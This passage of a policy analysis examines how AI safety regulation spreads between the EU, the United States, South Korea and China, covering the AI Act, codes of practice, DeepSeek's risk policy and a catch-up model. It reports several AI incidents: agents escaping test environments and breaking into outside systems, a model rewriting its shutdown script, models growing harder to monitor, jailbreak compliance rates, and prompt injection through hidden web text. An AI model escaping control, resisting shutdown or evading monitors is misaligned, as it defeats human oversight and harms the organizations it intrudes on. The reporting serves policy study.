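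Those limits have lasted and have become much stricter. California's freedom to set stricter rules has been less secure, because it depends on federal permission. The first Trump administration withdrew permission for the state's greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025, Congress and Trump cancelled permission for a newer rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

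### The ban on foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other country had a comparable law, and several European countries let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income.

American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. They were in the position of the lone careful developer in the prisoner's dilemma. Congress could help them by weakening the law or by trying to get other countries to adopt it. In 1988 it did both, softening parts of the Act and asking the president to negotiate a similar ban among the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

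Talks began in 1989 and moved slowly, because governments whose companies were winning contracts through bribery had little reason to stop it. The Clinton administration made the issue a priority and publicized contracts that American companies had lost to bribery. Corruption scandals in Europe also made it embarrassing for governments there to defend the practice. The OECD members and a few other countries signed an anti-bribery convention in December 1997, 20 years after the American law, and it took effect in 1999.

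Countries that signed did not always enforce the rules. The United States had begun prosecuting foreign companies with links to its markets, and in 2008 the German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million. In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries were about 20 times as likely to bring their own first case if American authorities had already acted against one of their companies. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International still rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers.

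In February 2025, Trump paused enforcement of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days because he thought it put American companies at a disadvantage, as the companies themselves had complained in the 1970s. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption taskforce, which shows that the rule had gained support outside the country that started it. However, China has never joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention.

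An American law on AI safety could create a similar lobby, because developers bound by it would want their foreign rivals to face the same duties. They would also want Congress to repeal it. Few politicians would vote openly to legalize bribery again, but a developer can argue much more respectably for developing AI faster.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses before its creditors lose anything. A bank with more capital is safer but usually less profitable. After Mexico failed to pay its debts in 1982, several large American banks looked dangerously short of capital, and in 1983 Congress told regulators to make them hold more. The banks objected that Japanese rivals held less and so could lend more cheaply.

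In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard for banks and signaled that they might apply it to foreign banks operating in their countries. International banks could hardly do without offices in New York and London. Japan agreed to join within months. In July 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from 12 countries, adopted an accord that required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, and none for loans to the governments of rich countries.

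Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that Japan accepted it because exclusion would have cost more. But Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings towards the requirement, which made it easy to meet until Japanese share prices collapsed.

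The accord spread to more than 100 countries, and the 8 percent minimum remains. Banks soon found ways to meet the minimum without becoming much safer, by moving loans off their books or into categories with low risk weights. The committee rewrote the rules in 2004 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States, the European Union and Britain have each postponed parts of the latest version, partly to avoid burdening their own banks before the others burden theirs.

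This was by far the quickest of the three cases, taking 18 months from the Anglo-American agreement to the accord, but 18 months is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario. The regulators could also inspect a foreign bank's accounts and shut its branch. Governments have no equally simple way to measure how safely a foreign developer trains its models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

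The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, separately from AI products. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places such a model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

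Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer, whatever its revenue, must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

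Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Union's executive, the European Commission, published in July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Under the safety chapter, a company must base its decision to go ahead with a model on whether the risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organization. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares these measures with the frameworks of the five leading American developers, which overlap considerably with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the chapter also commits companies to inform staff about whistleblower protection and not to retaliate against those who go to the authorities.

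The Code goes beyond the American frameworks because a regulator can check whether a company follows it. However, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

| Position on the Code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
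| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Not signed | Meta, and every Chinese developer |

The list comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as it stood in September 2026. Kroet (2025) points out that companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta, which refused to sign, must prove its compliance another way, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

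Chinese developers have also not signed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that about 190 organizations had signed it by August 2026, but that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company among them. According to the article, signing might provoke the Chinese government to restrict the export of the developers' models, but developers who don't sign face higher compliance costs in Europe and lose any say in how the rules develop.

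### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

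The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, had found its approach very cooperative before the requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

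On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

The incidents were the escapes from testing that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since.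 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has announced no fine or recall, but it is a foreign regulator questioning the companies about work they did in the United States.

The Union has delayed other parts of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI were due to start applying in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

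### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI expected parts of the draft Act to change both companies' conduct and foreign law. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to comply worldwide, and that the Act would shape what other governments understood by trustworthy AI. The draft they studied did not include the chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared.

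Nobody can yet check the forecast about high-risk systems, since those rules will not apply until the end of 2027. The record on general-purpose models partly supports it. Almost every leading American developer has signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's Code for these models. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). These companies generally use one safety framework worldwide, so any changes they make to it for the EU apply to customers everywhere.

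It is harder to find practices that companies adopted because of the Act. Most had frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code's drafters borrowed from them, so much of the influence ran from American companies to Brussels. The most suggestive evidence of an effect is that xAI published the final version of its framework on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the Act's duties began. But in February 2026, the Code did not prevent Anthropic, which had already signed it, from dropping its pledge to pause.

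DeepSeek published a policy on catastrophic risks on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code asks signatories to assess nearly the same four risks. The match may reflect European influence, but DeepSeek could also have drawn on American frameworks or Chinese guidance.

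Among governments, South Korea has come closest to following the European Union. Its parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it requires companies to label AI-generated content and imposes special duties for "high-impact" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes. Large foreign companies have to appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the risks.

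The Korean law is much weaker. It bans no uses of AI, and the highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined 15,000 times as much in Europe. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Yet South Korea's duties for sensitive uses took effect almost two years before similar European duties are due to apply, so a government that follows another's law does not necessarily wait when the other delays.

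Some governments outside the EU have used the AI Act's categories in their own laws, as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, but few have copied its powers to judge a model's safety and remove it from sale. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes AI and contains no penalties. A Canadian bill with duties for high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025. The laws in California and New York impose lighter duties on frontier developers than the AI Act does.

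Lancieri and colleagues forecast the opposite, that neither the European Union nor the United States would manage to impose its AI rules on the other. They think governments have too much at stake to let foreigners set the rules, and they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. So far, their forecast describes governments' behaviour better than companies'.

### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier AI

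The Union has about 450 million people and many rich companies, and the leading American developers all sell there and would not lightly give up that market. But Europeans also depend on these developers. In June 2026, American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline around the world, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned about what such a shutdown could do to European customers. The Commission would inflict the same loss on them if it ordered a leading model off the market. Developers know this, so the threat of a recall is less credible. Chinese developers sell less directly in Europe, so the Union has less leverage over them.

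Limited regulatory capacity is a clear weakness. When enforcement began, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Dozens of companies received requests for information. In a November letter to the Union's leaders, several campaign groups and researchers said that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a model used.

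The AI Act's standards are strict on paper, in that the Act lets officials order a developer to reduce a model's risks, which no American law in force does. However, the Code has each company propose its own tests of acceptable risk, so how strict the Act is in practice depends on whether the AI Office accepts weak tests. The Office has not yet publicly rejected a company's tests.

European consumers cannot move away, but the work that makes a model dangerous already happens mostly outside Europe. Lancieri and colleagues compare this with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then offered Europeans a service built on the scans. European copyright law did not apply to the copying because it happened outside the Union. To close this gap, the AI Act requires developers to respect European copyright law wherever they train their models,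 but it has no equivalent rule about the pace or security of foreign research.

Whether developers can cheaply make separate versions for different countries depends on what the rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody would train a second one for Europe. So if a company tests its model for biological risks or removes dangerous material from the training data, users everywhere benefit. Filters, features and release dates are easy to vary by country. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its models that process images to users in the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation there, but released them elsewhere.

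The trade channel can therefore spread testing much better than delay. Suppose Europe supplies a fifth of a developer's revenue, and a European rule requires another month of tests before release. If the developer holds the model back only in Europe, it loses a month of European sales. If it waits everywhere, it loses five times as much. It also gives up a month's head start, which in Gan's model costs a company racing two rivals 2.5 percent of its expected value. Almost any developer would release the model outside Europe first.

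### Models that never reach the market

AI systems that speed up AI research are most useful to a developer that keeps them to itself. But the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. A recital adds that these duties do not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes two ways around this obstacle. A developer might build the model into an internal AI system that the Act does cover, or courts might read "placing on the market" to include making a model available for the company's own business in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. OpenAI had reported that a research model it used only internally played the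 broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. But both arguments depend on courts reading the Act generously, and a company that ran its internal models only in California would have a good argument against the second.

The Commission takes a narrower position. An official told Euronews that it will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the Union's market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product put into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among other legal experts and notes that a Google model had also entered three real companies' systems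 during a test.

The Commission's approach has precedents. Competition authorities in the United States and the Union once pursued only cartels on their own territory. Lancieri and colleagues describe how they later began to punish foreign cartels that raised prices at home. If European courts accepted the same logic for AI, developers would have a stronger reason to secure their test environments, wherever those were. They could still train more capable models as fast as they liked, provided nothing escaped into Europe. Only the governments of the countries where developers work can regulate internal research directly. For most frontier models, those countries are the United States and China.

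Open-weight models are difficult to regulate because they cannot be recalled once they are released. European companies increasingly use Chinese ones, which cost less and can run on a company's own computers. Huxiu reports that Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen model into its software. The European Commission can regulate what Siemens sells, but it has little power over a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in Europe.

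In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's model and run it without the company's involvement.

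## Do Chinese developers and regulators follow foreign safety practice?

China is the hardest test of whether safety standards spread between rivals. It has the strongest frontier developers outside the United States, and neither the United States nor the European Union can make law for them. Chinese companies and officials have still adopted several practices that resemble foreign ones. A developer that publishes a safety framework may be copying Anthropic, satisfying its own regulators or trying to reassure foreign governments. The framework's date, wording and citations sometimes show which of these motives explains it.

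### What Chinese law requires

China has no dedicated AI law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Its regulators write a separate rule for each technology or use that worries them, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The rule that matters most to developers, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and covers services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records that 48 new services completed the process in the first two months of 2026.

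Chinese officials can therefore keep a chatbot from the public until it passes their tests, a power that the MONITOR Act would give the American government over advanced models. Chinese officials did not copy this power from foreign safety frameworks, because the measures took effect a month before Anthropic published the first one.

The tests mostly concern content. A national standard lists 31 risks under headings such as socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. A developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The list has no heading for help with biological weapons or for models that resist human control. Enforcement also focuses mainly on content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the duty to label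 AI-generated content, which began in September 2025.

Chinese rules also differ from foreign ones in what triggers them. California and the European Union use the number of computing operations used to train a model, while China's 2026 rules on AI companions use the number of users. According to the University of Cologne, a provider needs a new security assessment when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A user threshold makes sense if the worry is influence over the public, but it misses models that a company uses only for its own research. The 2023 measures do not cover those models either.

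Some newer rules come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Under an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the government will strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, this could lead to further regulation. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In them, the agencies ask developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

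The agent guidelines probably had a domestic cause. That spring, many Chinese people were installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent written by an Austrian programmer. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden text on web pages could trick it into leaking data. A guide from the Ministry of State Security then drew more than a million views on a Chinese social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The agent guidelines came two months later.

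By November 2026, Chinese officials were preparing legislation and safety standards that would run from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. China still has no equivalent of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The forum post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that passing a similar law would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible.

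### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk mainly in non-binding documents. In September 2024, a standards committee under the CAC published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, published a year later, added preventing loss of control as a governing principle. It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

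The frameworks may still have practical effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects version 2.0 to foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations. A 2026 draft standard for classifying AI applications already mirrors the risk categories in version 2.0, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

The worry about AI that copies itself and seeks power comes largely from British and American researchers. China signed the Bletchley summit declaration ten months before the first framework appeared. The committee presented the framework as carrying out a diplomatic initiative that China launched in October 2023, and published it in English as well as Chinese. This suggests that officials took up a foreign idea at least partly for a foreign audience.

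Since then the idea has reached the top of the government. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She adds that he may not mean what safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu, in the same forum, says Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and became more interested as those models neared the frontier. If she is right, officials might have reached this position without any foreign example.

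Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Graylin writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that regulators still focus on content, and that most frontier developers treat safety as complying with government rules.

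### What Chinese companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all published something around the deadline, but Zhipu missed it. All of them had made the same promise to the same governments, so the difference suggests that a summit deadline mainly influences companies that also face pressure at home.

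In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about what the models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which quotes him, warns that the Communist Party's political aims constrain the companies and that the state's idea of safety is very different.

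The Chinese commitments resemble those made at Seoul seven months earlier, but leave out the most demanding parts, which were promises to define intolerable levels of risk and to hold back any model that exceeded them. Diplomacy may have influenced the timing too. Two months later, around the Paris summit, China introduced its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has traced the origins of this counterpart.

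Researchers brought danger thresholds for AI models to China. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings, much as Western frameworks pair capability thresholds with safeguards. This is the clearest case of foreign practice entering China, though neither organization sells a leading commercial model.

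### What developers disclose, and how they score

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its AI Safety Index. That December, it gave them each a D and Alibaba a D−, compared with a C+ for Anthropic. The institute acknowledged that its index rewards self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in China, where the state already regulates AI.

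Tests of the models themselves are less open to that objection. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested a DeepSeek model using a common technique for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but Chinese testers have found similar problems. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

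In 2026, several Chinese companies became more careful:

- Alibaba had already published a report on its alignment methods and adversarial testing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.
- Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It also opened a site disclosing more than 2,400 security flaws that its models had found, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.
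- Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and in August the model got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By late October, Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
- ByteDance set up a new safety department by mid-October.

American companies had by then slowed some releases because of security risks, so the Chinese companies may have been following them. But the Chinese companies also had good reason to look responsible if they wanted to keep publishing their models. In July, Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions or licences for advanced models with the companies, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

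### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy on catastrophic risks came 39 months after Anthropic's first framework. The policy requires one approval to offer a model online and another to publish its weights. For the second approval, DeepSeek rates the model in each of four risk areas by comparing it with other companies' models (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
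|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, ethics committee's approval |

DeepSeek will also test every model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get the filters. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters and 12 percent with them.

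Much of the policy has Chinese sources. It refers to the red lines in the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The ethics committee also has a basis in domestic rules. China has required institutional ethics reviews for high-risk AI work since 2023, according to Chambers. Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026) reports that ten regulators issued more detailed measures in April 2026.

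The tiers also resemble a domestic plan. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by August, Beijing was moving towards a system in which companies could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. DeepSeek, which is partly state-owned, may have been preparing for this system. Foreign practice therefore seems to have influenced DeepSeek's policy, but only indirectly, since the idea of red lines had already entered a Chinese framework.

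Because the tiers are relative, other companies' releases can loosen DeepSeek's policy. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 for biological risk and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If a careless rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is just as dangerous. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals has the same weakness.

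The comparison with closed models could have the opposite effect, with an American slowdown making DeepSeek more cautious about publishing weights. If American developers stopped at a score of 80, DeepSeek's next model might reach 80 and face the strictest conditions. If they moved on to 95, a DeepSeek model scoring 85 would only be L2. The tiers would not stop DeepSeek from training stronger models, though.

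DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full safety analyses. But it promises a statement with each future release about the risks it assessed and why it went ahead. 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with profit (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

### Why a leader's example counts for less in China

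Amodei's best evidence for a race to the top was recruitment, but the Chinese and American labour markets for AI researchers are largely separate. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Those who do go abroad may not want to work for Anthropic. The physicist Yao Shunyu left it for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because he objected to its statements about China.

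Customers in mainland China cannot easily reward a safer foreign company, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models there and a foreign developer that wanted to would have to pass the CAC's assessment. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly soon after American export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* places the launch within a wider effort by Chinese companies to win users who want alternatives to Western models. The absence of a leading American model was a chance to gain customers, regardless of why it was absent.

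Chinese newspapers report on foreign safety measures. 刘's article, for example, describes Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. But Chinese journalists and campaigners work under censorship, and can put far less pressure on a national champion than their American counterparts put on OpenAI. State media also attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic.

Open-weight release also makes some foreign safety methods, such as filters and monitoring, less useful. Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep publishing weights, because doing so wins users abroad and, as Cheung and Wang explain, helps make up for a shortage of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Lawfare expects officials to change their view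 once hackers use such models in ways that embarrass the Party, which would again be a domestic reason for regulation.

Several developers told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make safety worse by leaving less computing power for tests. They have an interest in saying so, but safety work does compete with other uses of chips, so the argument has some merit.

### Influence from China

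China required labels on realistic synthetic media from January 2023, before the European Union passed its AI Act. There is little sign that Europe copied the Chinese rule, and China and Europe may each have been responding to deepfakes.

China has more influence through its models. Companies in many countries build on them, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls them unavoidable in the global market. Those companies also get the models' safeguards, or lack of them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because tighter restrictions made American models less useful.

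Beijing is also building its own international institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. It focuses on training and capacity building for developing countries, but Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) sees it as part of a bid to set rules. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. If those standards spread through the organization, political censorship could spread with them.

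Governments can copy each other's restrictions as well as their safety standards. Reports that Beijing was considering export limits on models appeared less than four weeks after the American controls of 12 June. The July discussions were partly about theft and leaks of Chinese technology, which have little to do with whether a model is safe. By late October, China had new AI export controls. Concordia AI does not expect these controls to end open-weight releases.

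### The channels that remain

Published research is the easiest part of safety practice to share between countries. A Chinese developer can use an American test for dangerous capabilities without trusting the company that wrote it, and foreign researchers can examine Chinese models whose weights are public. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They found the effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models as well as in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

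Chinese and foreign scientists also meet to discuss AI safety. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026), whose advisory panel includes a representative nominated by China, and he took part in Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai last summer. Such contact helps explain how the idea of red lines reached a Chinese framework, although scientists who accept the idea cannot make companies adopt it.

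Foreign customers may become more important to Chinese developers. Graylin reports that these developers earn little from text models at home and get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. A bank in Frankfurt or Singapore can ask for test results before it signs a contract. The bank has less leverage if it can download the model for free, but the developer also earns nothing from the download.

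Scientific journals also have some leverage. In September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek rebuffed the Italian data protection authority, *Nature* published the company's paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

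## Why can one country's restraint fail or backfire?

In the first example with two developers, each got a payoff of 2 without a law. A law that penalized only A made A careful but left B careless, which lowered A's payoff to 1 and raised B's to 4. Suppose A is American and B is Chinese. The two countries have no common legislature or court that could penalize both developers, and each can hide its developers' work from the other. Congress could try to punish B, for example by barring it from the American market. But this would make B careful only if B lost more than 1 from the ban and American officials could tell when B had been careless.

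The same law would work in a stag hunt, where B gets 3 if it matches A's care and only 2 if it doesn't. Once American law guaranteed that A would be careful, B would be careful too, without any penalty. So the effect of one country's restraint depends heavily on which game the two countries are in. It also depends on how long a country can hold back before its rival catches up.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

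A country that stops developing stronger models loses its lead gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower to the takeoff model described earlier. The follower advances through both its own research and diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and findings. Diffusion is fastest when the follower has the most left to learn, so Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month.

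Call the gap *G* and the speed of the follower's own research *a*. The follower then moves at *a* + δ*G*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion fades, so the follower's speed falls at the rate δ. It starts at *a* + δ*G*₀, where *G*₀ is the gap at the time of the halt, and has dropped to *a* by the time the gap closes. The catch-up time is the logarithm of the ratio between these two speeds, divided by δ:

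ln((*a* + δ*G*₀)/*a*)/δ = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

Here *u* is δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts.

Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and δ is 13.2 percent a month. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month and would close the gap in six months at that speed. But after six months it has closed only 69 points and slowed to 7.5 points a month, so it needs another six months to close the remaining 31. The formula gives the same answer, since *u* is 3.9 and ln(4.9)/0.132 is 12 months.

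Gan inferred the amount of diffusion rather than measuring it. He took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In his full model, where research speeds up as models improve and computing power grows, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower were keeping pace through its own research alone, it would catch up in six months. A government that overestimates how much its rival is copying will therefore also overestimate how long it can stop before the rival catches up.

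### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion then stops before the gap closes. If the leader moves more slowly than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first. In the example, the leader has to move at least 3.4 points a month to keep its lead, about a fifth of its earlier speed.

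A leader can stay ahead and still lose most of its time to react. If it advanced by 5 points a month, its lead would shrink from 100 points towards 12. If it then had to stop, the follower could catch up in about three months.

In the full model, a leader has to put about 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research to be sure of staying ahead, compared with 50 percent at full speed. That small share is enough because the follower's research moves at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

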